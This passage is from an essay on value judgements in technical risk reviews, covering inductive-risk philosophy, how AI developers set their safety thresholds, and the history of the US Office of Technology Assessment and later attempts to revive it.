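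This can fit with the 1996 committee's wish to involve other people throughout. The panel can help decide what to test and later discuss what the results mean without being in the room while the chemists score them. If it asks for another test after seeing the results, the testers can run it and report it as an addition, leaving the original findings unchanged.

Separate authors are still not independent if they all work for Okoye. A tester who wants a promotion can guess what Okoye would like to read, even if a separate panel judges the ethics. Giving the panel more power could make matters worse. If it could block any release that added more than 2 in 100,000, a tester who believed in Larch would have a strong reason to get a result of 1.9. The company would then need outsiders to repeat some of the tests, especially when a result fell just below the limit.

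## Whether technical findings can be free of value judgements

The separated review of Larch puts the test results in one part and the ethics in another. Both this arrangement and the case for narrow reviews depend on testers being able to write up their results without making value judgements. Since the late 1940s, some philosophers have argued that scientists can't do this, however honest and careful they are.

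### How sure is sure enough

The best-known version of the argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He thought the usual arguments were weak. Scientists choose which problems to study, for example, but that choice comes before the research starts. They also have prejudices, but a good scientist tries to keep them out of the laboratory. Rudner looked for a value judgement that even a perfect scientist would have to make.

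Richard Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Even if the statistics were identical in both cases, most people would want far more evidence for the claim about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

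This is the argument from inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner's most striking example was the first atomic explosion. Before it, Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that the bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner asked what probability they had required, why they had not required a higher one, and whether anyone had thought about the problem in those terms. Outsiders now ask AI developers much the same questions.

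### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Scientists could try to avoid the argument by neither accepting nor rejecting hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that their job is to say how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. On this view, Larch's testers would report a 2 per cent chance that the model gives workable routes to poisons with its safeguards on, rather than call the model safe.

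Reporting the figure without a verdict lets people with different needs use it. A company about to offer Larch to the public might find 2 per cent far too high, while six trained chemists in a locked laboratory might accept it. If the testers wrote "safe", they would be guessing which of these readers they were writing for.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. The argument is clever but not decisive, because a gambler can offer odds of 50 to 1 without first accepting a theory that those odds are correct, and perhaps a scientist can be 2 per cent confident in the same way.

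Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. The distinction matters for AI reviews because a chemist can have a vague sense of Larch's dangers in private, but her report has to contain something definite, such as "3 in 100,000, plausible range 1.5 to 9". The range might end at 9 if she leaves a one-in-ten chance that the truth lies outside it, or at 30 if she leaves only a one-in-a-hundred chance. Both ranges could honestly express the same beliefs, so she has to choose how much of the worst case to show, knowing that 30 will alarm the board much more than 9.

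### The choices behind a probability

Jeffrey, and later the philosopher Ernan McMullin, thought that whoever uses a scientific result should weigh the consequences of its being wrong. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas objected that users often can't. By the time anyone calculates a probability, scientists have already chosen a method, sorted the data and settled on an interpretation. Any of these choices could be mistaken, and the people who rely on the result will never hear about most of them. Douglas added that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, especially since the public tends to believe what scientists say.

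Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Some rats develop cancer without any dioxin, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as real. A strict standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. A false positive can lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry, while a false negative can leave the public exposed. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

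Experts can disagree about how to classify the same data. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to American dioxin rules. Pathologists examined the study's slides of female rats' livers at least three times, for Dow, the Environmental Protection Agency and the paper industry, and their tumour counts differed. For the third reading, in 1990, seven experts used a new classification meant to make the task clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted, and they described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation.

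A pathologist will miss some cancers by calling every borderline growth harmless, or report cancers that aren't there by calling them all malignant. Not telling the pathologists which rats received dioxin would help, because any bias would then affect dosed and undosed rats about equally. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could often tell which rats had received them, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

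The results also needed interpreting. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, and some scientists took this as evidence of a safe dose. But each group had only 50 rats, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent of them. Other scientists could therefore reasonably assume that the risk shrank with the dose but never disappeared. The American committee of 1983 wanted agencies to settle in advance which of these assumptions to use.

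Larch's testers would face similar problems. Suppose the model names the right reaction for making a poison but gets the temperature wrong. A chemist who worries about poisonings may count the route as workable, because a competent criminal could correct the temperature, while a chemist who worries about needless delay may not. The company could hide from the chemists whether the safeguards were on, but a polite refusal would reveal that they were.

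Douglas's argument is stronger than Rudner's because it doesn't depend on scientists announcing a verdict. A follower of Jeffrey could still ask the pathologists for a probability on each slide and the chemists for a probability on each route, then carry that uncertainty through to the final figure. That might work for a few important choices, but no team could do it for the hundreds of small ones in a real review, so the testers have to treat some things as settled.

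### A strict test and a lenient test

The value judgement is easiest to see in a pass-or-fail test. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and reviewers can choose between two rules for flagging models. The strict rule misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe ones. The lenient rule misses 40 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones.

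| Errors per model reviewed | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model missed | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 |
| Safe model flagged | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

Over 1,000 models, the strict rule prevents 30 misses and causes 135 extra false alarms, or 4.5 for each miss prevented. It is the better rule only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. More testing would not determine how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, just as it would not determine which is worse in the earlier choice between a model that gives up too easily and one that exceeds its permissions.

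The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the strict rule prevents 3 misses per 1,000 models and causes about 149 extra false alarms. The rule is then justified only if a miss is at least 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The share of dangerous models is a factual matter, but nobody has a long enough record of frontier models to calculate it.

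Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities would improve the report here. If one model in ten is dangerous, a model that passes the strict test still has about a 1 in 73 chance of being dangerous, and one that passes the lenient test has about a 1 in 22 chance. Readers who see only the word "passed" can't tell which chance applies. Even with the probabilities, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a release.

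Better tests can sometimes end the argument over the threshold. A test that missed 10 per cent of dangerous models and flagged only 5 per cent of safe ones would beat both the strict rule and the lenient one, however bad anyone thought a miss was. This is a good reason to fund better testing before spending a month on the ethics of the threshold.

### How developers explain their thresholds

Real thresholds contain the same kind of choice. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two types of threshold that members use. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could make extreme harm possible if the company released it without further safeguards. A deployment threshold marks how much risk may remain once the safeguards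 are in place.

Companies seldom explain why they draw either line where they do. Ziosi and colleagues found little explicit justification for the thresholds in the five frameworks they compared. Most described a worrying capability in words, without saying how likely or severe harm would be at that level. It was also unclear whether a company's thresholds for different dangers, such as weapons and automated research, represented the same amount of risk. Aviation, by contrast, has a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous operation, and a passenger can object that this figure is too high.

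Ziosi and colleagues considered Anthropic one of the most explicit of the five, because it explained that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Those rules explain why the scheme has levels, but they do less to explain why a model should move up a level at one degree of skill rather than slightly earlier.

Even the definition of severe harm varies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Under the British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A poisoning that killed 200 people would meet the first definition but not the second. OpenAI's thresholds could also be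 read as equating one death with $20 million of damage, though the company does not present them that way.

OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a version of the strict rule, which accepts more false alarms to avoid misses, so it shows that OpenAI thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm. But the company doesn't say how large its "appropriate safety margins" are, and it bases its final determination on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so readers can't tell whether it thinks a miss is 5 times as bad or 5,000 times. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the company's other framework, similarly complains that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

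Anthropic's record of changes to its policy contains more reasoning than most frameworks do. An early version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in scaling, between the models it tested and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer. That is a fair account of the science, but someone more worried about missing a threshold could have cited the same uncertainty to argue for a larger buffer. Anthropic instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and left them to judge what "far enough" meant.

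The threshold for automated AI research has caused the most trouble. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then the company had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response, because the company can tolerate many false alarms if each one requires only a report, and that makes a very strict rule easy to defend. The same rule would be much harder to defend if each false alarm delayed a release by six months.

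In July, Anthropic had to decide whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace stayed the same because other sources of progress were declining. It decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Measurement could not have settled the question, because the answer depended on which future the company most wanted to be warned about.

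The harshest critics want developers to publish numbers. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks dating from early 2025 or before. They believe that superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster if anyone built it now. They found that none of the companies stated how much remaining risk it considered acceptable or allowed adequately for dangerous models that pass the tests. They pointed out that Google DeepMind wrote of models "reaching" a critical level when it could only know which models it had assessed as reaching one. In the example above, the 10 or 40 dangerous models in every 1,000 that pass have reached that level without being assessed as reaching it.

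Google DeepMind had partly explained how it chose its levels. It looked for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then set each level at the minimum abilities needed. Collman and colleagues object that this leaves out the ways nobody has foreseen. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including a figure, even a guess, for what they have missed. A sceptic might reply that a made-up number looks more scientific than it is. Collman and colleagues answer that an honest estimate would show how uncertain it was, and that mature industries such as spaceflight already publish the odds of catastrophic failure.

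Some of the frameworks have improved since then. OpenAI now says that a single round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do. But the gap between AI companies and older industries remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The engineers identify the hazards, then set and document an acceptable level of risk. Without that level, nobody can judge whether the system is acceptably safe.

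The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that the question of acceptable risk extends "beyond technical considerations" and calls for public discussion and suitable governance to settle it. In the meantime, each company has to set its own risk thresholds, and it usually publishes them without its reasoning. Critics of the US Office of Technology Assessment similarly accused it of hiding value judgements in apparently neutral reports.

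### How much this concedes to wider reviews

Defenders of narrow reviews have to concede that "below the threshold" and "low risk" are not purely technical findings, but they can keep most of their position. Once the chemists have agreed what counts as a workable route, whether Larch produces 7 of them does not depend on anyone's politics.

Douglas limits the role she gives values. They can help a scientist decide how much evidence to demand, but they can't be evidence. A pathologist may reasonably look twice at a borderline growth because a missed cancer would be serious, but if he sees a tumour because he wants stricter regulation, he has made a mistake. Likewise, a tester who thinks patients urgently need Larch may argue for a more lenient rule before the tests begin, but the patients' need is not evidence that Larch is safe.

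The argument from inductive risk also doesn't justify writing about ethics and strategy in general. Choosing between the strict and lenient rules requires comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. It doesn't require knowing whether bystanders consented to the risk or what China will do next year. Those subjects may belong in a review for other reasons.

Value judgements can still enter a technical finding through the comparison between a strict rule and a lenient one. Suppose that a miss does $360 million of harm, and that a false alarm costs patients $30 million in delayed treatment and the company $90 million in lost sales. If only the patients' loss counts, a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and the strict rule is better. If the lost sales count too, a miss is only 3 times as bad, and the lenient rule is better. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether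 the company's revenue should be weighed against public safety. Whoever is accountable for the release should decide that in writing before the tests begin.

Testers can make that decision easier by reporting the break-even figure. People who disagree about ethics can all accept that a miss must be more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay to justify the strict rule, because that figure is a matter of arithmetic. Reporting it preserves much of what Jeffrey wanted. It also shows when the philosophical problem hardly matters. If one board member thinks that missing a model capable of mass poisoning is 200 times as bad as a needless delay, and another thinks it is 10,000 times as bad, both will choose the strict rule. They would do so even if only one model in a hundred were dangerous, which would raise the break-even figure to 49.5.

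When opinions fall on both sides of the break-even figure, somebody has to choose and say why. Rudner thought scientists who made such choices unconsciously or haphazardly left part of their method uncontrolled, and that objectivity meant being precise about them. This would add two sentences to the Larch review. The testers would include the break-even figure in their findings, and Okoye would state in her decision how much worse she thinks a miss is than a false alarm.

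## The US Office of Technology Assessment: disputes over its scope and its closure

For two decades, staff at the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied almost any effect a technology might have, but they usually stopped short of telling Congress what to do. This restraint did not keep Congress from closing the office in 1995, although defenders of narrow reviews expect experts to make fewer enemies if they report findings and leave decisions to others.

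### A wide subject and no recommendations

OTA's legal mandate extended beyond technical questions from the start. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the office to provide "competent, unbiased information" about the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

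The sponsors did rule out advice on how to vote. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes the opposition they faced. Industry leaders feared regulation in disguise, and critics called the idea "technology harassment". Members of Congress were more worried about losing power to experts. In the February 1972 House debate, the Ohio Republican Delbert Latta objected that a committee report had called the office's board a "policymaking body". John Davis, the Democrat in charge of the bill, immediately agreed that the wording was unfortunate. Marvin Esch, a Republican who supported the bill, promised that the office would not recommend a course for Congress. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans split 76 to 79.

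Members of Congress also made sure they would control the office. Under the original bill, the president would have appointed four members of its board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted the likely votes and warned that the White House would end up choosing the director. Congress settled on a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a full assessment.

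OTA generally kept Esch's promise by setting out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2006 that this suited politicians. The National Academies generally try to agree on a recommendation, he said, but many members of Congress would rather see the advantages and drawbacks of each option and decide for themselves than have experts tell them what to do.

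### Who chose the questions

Emilio Daddario, who had championed the office in Congress, became its first director. He had imagined it as an early-warning system, with outside scientists helping to decide which technologies needed attention. But the board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute in his own health subcommittee. The outside advisory council was supposed to comment on proposed topics, but the board went ahead without waiting for the council's next meeting, which was a month away. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

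Two years later the office was in serious trouble. Marjorie Holt, a Republican, left the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), and Congress had cut the office's budget. Daddario resigned that year.

Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, was a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist. He drew up a list of priorities for the office and wanted to bring Congress facts and ideas from outside. This was closer to Daddario's original plan than anything OTA had done under him, but the board disliked it. Some members complained that Peterson neglected committees in favour of long-range studies, and he left after barely a year.

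The physicist John Gibbons took over in 1979 and began surveying committees every year about their needs. The board stopped involving itself in hiring and in the choice of advisory panels. Gibbons had given up much of Peterson's claim to set the agenda, but his staff gained more freedom in how they answered Congress's questions. They still had some influence over those questions, because they suggested topics to committees, which then formally "requested" the studies. A Senate aide described this as continual lobbying.

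Peterson's failure is therefore weak evidence that a technical body should avoid social questions. The law already allowed OTA to study them. Congress objected mainly to an appointed official deciding which questions deserved its attention.

Under Gibbons, a full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. A panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups, criticised the work as it developed. Up to 100 outsiders might review a draft, and the board had to approve the final report before release.

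Some of these studies seem to have changed the law. A 2023 article in the Washington Monthly recounts that Congress added mammograms and Pap smears to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, after OTA found that they improved health at low cost. Congress also banned most private employers from using lie detectors after OTA questioned their accuracy. When OTA found that an $86 billion synthetic fuel programme would not be cost-effective, Congress withdrew nearly three-quarters of the money. OTA's reports may not have been decisive. Falling oil prices in the 1980s, for example, also weakened the case for synthetic fuel. But politicians could act on a report that didn't tell them what to do.

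### The missile defence paper of 1984

OTA's worst dispute began with a subject that looked highly technical. In March 1983, President Reagan called for research into defences that would eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. This idea became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it and commissioned a study from Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked for the office. That November, the senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish his findings in time for a hearing the following April.

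The study appeared as a background paper, which didn't need the board's approval. The director could also spend up to $30,000 on a study without asking the board, and Carter's cost $29,700. That figure comes from Warner (1984), *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a hostile account written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The price looks like a way of avoiding the board, but Warner offers no evidence that anyone chose it for that reason, and contractors often ask for nearly the maximum. The board had little time to react, because OTA sent its members the paper on 23 April and Pressler released it the next day.

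In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) wrote that "the focus is technical", though he also discussed strategy and arms control without assessing them in detail. The most ambitious missile defence plans called for lasers and other beam weapons to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. An American MX missile burned for three minutes and reached an altitude of 200 kilometres. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of about the same size could burn out in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried a quarter less payload. The defenders would then have far less time to shoot, and some beams could not penetrate the atmosphere to that altitude. The Soviet Union could also build more missiles, use decoys or attack the satellites on which the defence depended.

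A missile defence for cities would have to be almost perfect. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles. If a defence stopped 99 per cent of them, 14 would still get through. If each carried ten warheads, as many as an MX, they could deliver 140 nuclear weapons.

Carter called the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that it should not be "the basis of public expectation or national policy". People often repeat this as a verdict on the whole programme. The Washington Monthly, for example, reports that he thought the project had only a remote chance of working. But he reached a different conclusion about partial defences, which might protect missile silos or make a small attack less tempting. He wrote that the wisdom of building them "remains controversial", and that judging it required "a complex and subjective balancing of goals and risks".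 He set out the main goals, the objections to them and the possible side effects, such as a Soviet shield that would make American missiles less effective.

Carter was therefore fairly careful about the limits of the technical evidence, but his conclusion about the perfect shield also included a judgement about how much politicians should stake on a small chance. Suppose research costs $20 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of producing such a shield. The research is worth funding if the shield would be worth more than $2 trillion, and someone who thinks mainly of burning cities might value it far more. Carter's conclusion doesn't rule out research on those terms.

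Few people treated the paper as the opinion of one contractor. Pressler cited it as proof that beam weapons had "little or no hope" of ending the nuclear threat. At the hearing on 25 April, Gibbons read large sections aloud and appeared to agree with them. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the paper represented OTA's official view, although the board had never reviewed it.

On 4 June, the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former under-secretary of defence. All three praised Carter's work and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and OTA kept the paper in circulation.

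Warner dismisses the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, but the only evidence Warner gives is that Townes had publicly opposed Reagan's programme. A better objection is that Kent, whom Gibbons asked to judge whether the paper should stand, had some connection to it. Carter's acknowledgements thank him among those who had helped.

### What the Heritage Foundation wanted changed

Warner accused OTA of revealing secrets, managing the study badly and publishing technical mistakes. An Army official had warned Carter and his manager that the draft contained sensitive material, and they published the paper without formal clearance. Carter had seen classified information but maintained that he could describe the subject adequately without it, because the important physics was well known. The FBI opened no investigation, and Kunkle's history concludes that the charge that OTA exposed defence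 secrets did not hold up.

The charge of bad management was stronger. Carter had recently co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that strongly opposed Reagan's programme. OTA's own advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study. Carter's link to the group doesn't show that he was wrong about fast-burning missiles, but Gibbons could have expected opponents to bring it up and hired a second author with different sympathies.

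Despite these complaints, Warner thought Congress needed OTA and that its general quality control was as careful as that of similar agencies. Some of his proposals would have improved it, including letting advisers publish dissents and printing the comments of any government agency that had supplied important information. If OTA had printed the Pentagon's objections alongside Carter's paper, readers could have compared the two without a fight over whether to withdraw the paper.

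Other proposals would have given politicians and interest groups more control over the findings. Warner wanted to require the congressional board's approval for every publication and to let advisory panels veto all or part of any report they considered biased or inaccurate. Panels could then have suppressed correct but embarrassing findings.

The case weakens the argument for narrow reviews. If Carter had left out the phrase about national policy, his critics would still have attacked his physics, his handling of secrets and his political sympathies. A purely technical paper showing that the Soviet Union could defeat the shield would have embarrassed the president almost as much.

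OTA recovered much of its reputation. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player", though the same year Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being "obsessed" with discrediting missile defence. After the dispute, OTA largely avoided contentious subjects, according to Kunkle.

### The closure in 1995

In November 1994, Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to shrink the federal government, and they began with Congress's own budget. OTA's budget had grown from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $40,000 for each member of Congress. This was a tiny part of federal spending, but closing the office allowed Republicans to say they had abolished an agency.

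Ron Packard, the California Republican whose subcommittee handled Congress's budget, mainly argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He told the House that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, could "do the same thing". This complaint predated OTA. In the 1972 debate, the Iowa Republican H.R. Gross wanted GAO to take on technology assessment. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, raised similar doubts in 1979.

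Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the General Accounting Office employed auditors, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was already busy with members' requests. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's staff and money into the research service, cutting 50 of 190 jobs and reducing the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would harm the research service. The transfer never took place, and Congress left OTA's work to other agencies without giving them its staff.

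Critics had a better case on speed. Some reports took 18 months or more to publish. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee that asked for a study on its first day might have only six months left to use it. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee from 1995, complained in 2001 that too many reports came after Congress had made its decisions. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, responded to such criticism by noting that many OTA reports were still useful in 2006. This is a good defence of the reports' quality, but it doesn't show that they arrived in time for the decisions they were meant to inform.

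It is harder to tell how much alleged bias contributed to the closure. Some Republicans had associated OTA with Kennedy since the 1970s, and the dispute over missile defence left lasting resentment. According to the Washington Monthly, this probably contributed. Packard, however, publicly called the staff "good, solid professionals" and said OTA had done a good job. His praise doesn't rule out private resentment, but he could argue for closing OTA without it.

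He also accused the office of having expanded its mission "to other areas beyond science". This is the most direct charge that the office went beyond its original task, but it is hard to reconcile with the broad task Congress set in 1972.

A wider scope could still have made the charge of duplication more plausible, since an office that studies prices and jobs will overlap with more agencies than one that studies only lasers. But Packard also pointed out that the research service already had a science division, so restricting OTA to science would not have answered his objection.

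### The complaint that OTA was too narrow

Other critics thought OTA had neglected the questions Packard wanted it to avoid. In a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, Richard Sclove argued that the office identified the ethical and social implications of technology inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service's history quotes his view that it sometimes gave the "misleading impression that public policy analysis can be objective". In his view, OTA obscured the value judgements involved in choosing what to study and how.

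Setting out options without recommending one can easily have this effect. Suppose a report on synthetic fuel offers Congress three options: a large subsidy, a small subsidy or none. Its authors can describe all three fairly and still assume that the country's problem is a shortage of fuel. Someone who thinks Americans should drive less would want a fourth option, but a member of Congress who reads only the first three might never notice the assumption.

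OTA could have reduced this problem, without making a recommendation, by explaining who had chosen the options and which ones they had left out. Readers would then have had a better chance to disagree with the choices made before the analysis began.

Sclove also thought OTA paid too little attention to effects that arise when apparently unrelated technologies interact, and that it had no good way of gathering ordinary people's informed views, as some European bodies later did. One former OTA employee called the charge that citizens had no part in its work "outrageous". The disagreement may partly be about which citizens they meant, since OTA consulted unions, companies and consumer groups, while Sclove wanted it to hear from laypeople as well. Fred Wood, another former employee, acknowledged that even consulting organised groups could take a long time and still end up unbalanced.

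There is no good evidence that Sclove's changes would have saved OTA. A longer chapter on ethics would have given Packard another example of work beyond science, and large public consultations would have further delayed reports that were already slow. The consultations might also have won the office supporters outside Washington, and in 1995 it badly needed people who would object to its closure.

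### Neutrality and the lack of defenders

The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained OTA's neutrality as a way to survive in Congress. The office worked for politicians of both parties, who could all see its reports and attack its budget. In his account, OTA avoided taking sides because recommending a policy that pleased one party risked making enemies in the other.

The early results support him. Peterson's bid for independence nearly ended the office, and Gibbons's more cautious approach helped it recover. In 1991, researchers from the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions on policy. Republicans, then in the minority, had less reason to attack an office that left policy choices to members of Congress.

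Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* argues that OTA's neutrality gave it few enemies but also left it without supporters who would fight for its budget. The essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's backing. Kunkle saw the same difficulty while Congress was considering closing the agency. If OTA avoided controversy, it risked becoming invisible and looking much like the research service, but if it became more assertive, the new Republican majority would have a stronger reason to abolish it.

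The suggestion that a party's backing would have helped OTA is unconvincing for 1995. The Democrats were the obvious party to back it, given Kennedy's early role and the missile defence dispute, but they had just lost both chambers. Close ties to them would probably have made OTA an even more tempting target. Partisan support might have helped in another year, but it would have disappeared whenever the majority changed, and OTA's studies could take nearly as long as a two-year Congress.

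Neutrality alone can't explain the closure either. The Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office also avoid recommending policies, and both survived. The difference was that Congress used them more routinely. Any member can ask the research service a question, and the budget office estimates what bills will cost, but Congress could pass almost any law without consulting OTA. Bimber himself observed that OTA's contribution was less formalised than its sister agencies'.

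OTA's procedures made matters worse because ordinary members could ask for a briefing or a background paper but could not order a full assessment. Twelve of Congress's 535 members sat on the board, and the office's strongest relationships were with them and with committee staff. When the leadership changed, many of those deciding OTA's future had little experience of its work. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that OTA had become credible and legitimate, but too few members had ever used it.

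Congress's lack of a regular need for OTA's work is a more persuasive explanation for its closure than too broad a scope or too much neutrality. An expert body may need to be neutral to keep both parties' trust, but that trust doesn't give Congress a regular need for its work. OTA could have answered more questions from ordinary members, or Congress could have required an assessment before spending large sums on a new technology. Neither change would have forced OTA to recommend a policy.

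### The successor at the Government Accountability Office

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so the office still exists in law, with no staff. Starting in 2002, Congress gave some of OTA's work to its auditing agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO published its first technology assessment, on the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, in November 2002. By April 2020 it had published 16, fewer than OTA could complete in a year.

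Congress became more interested after embarrassing hearings in 2018. Senator Orrin Hatch asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company could survive without charging users, and Zuckerberg had to explain that it sold advertisements. Hatch had sat on OTA's board in 1984 and asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate the missile defence paper.

In January 2019, GAO announced a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. Supporters of OTA wanted a separate agency instead, and the House approved $6 million to revive it that year, but the final budget did not include the money. At a hearing in 2019, 35 years after Carter's paper, the Florida Republican Bill Posey revived an old dispute by accusing OTA of having endangered national security with its missile defence work.

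GAO's team grew from 49 people in 2019 to about 150 by 2023. It responds to the complaint about slowness partly by writing two-page explanations that members of Congress can use in a debate. Like its parent agency, it is also interested in whether government programmes work and what they cost. In 2021 the team examined a proposed system for detecting biological attacks and warned that limits in the technology could cause more false alarms. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and withdrew the project, at least temporarily.

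The team has had less influence on broader policy. In 2022, as Congress worked on a law to support the American semiconductor industry, GAO staff compiled more than 70 policy options. The final law reflected many of them, but the work came late, and most of the options had already appeared elsewhere. The team's director, John Neumann, told the Washington Monthly that the team's influence on the law was probably limited. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, fears that GAO's auditing culture will leave less room in its technology assessments for studying what a technology might do to society.

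Being part of GAO does protect the technology team. GAO (2026) reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits to the federal government for the 2026 fiscal year. The figure covers the whole agency and doesn't show what the technology team contributed, but in a budget dispute it is much easier to defend an agency with that figure than with the value of a good report on solar power satellites.

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican in Congress introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as a separate office, the Congressional Office of Technology. Their joint announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), argues that closing OTA deprived Congress of unbiased expertise just as the digital age began. GAO's team would continue, and the new office would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional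 Research Service to avoid repeating their work.

Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. That would address the old complaint about slow reports and might persuade more members to use the office. It could also revive the complaint about duplication, because an office that mainly gives quick answers would look much like the research service. Kunkle made this point in 1995, when Walker wanted OTA to produce shorter studies. To do anything different, the new office will also need time and staff for long studies.

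The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget after adjusting for inflation. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one will expire in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

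## European parliamentary bodies: legitimacy, influence and closures

Many of the politicians who set up technology offices in Europe had OTA in mind. Members of the German parliament visited it in 1974, and one of the founders of the Danish Board of Technology said it had inspired him. But the European offices differ greatly from one another. For example, Germany's leaves value judgements to politicians, while the Dutch one tries to start public debates.

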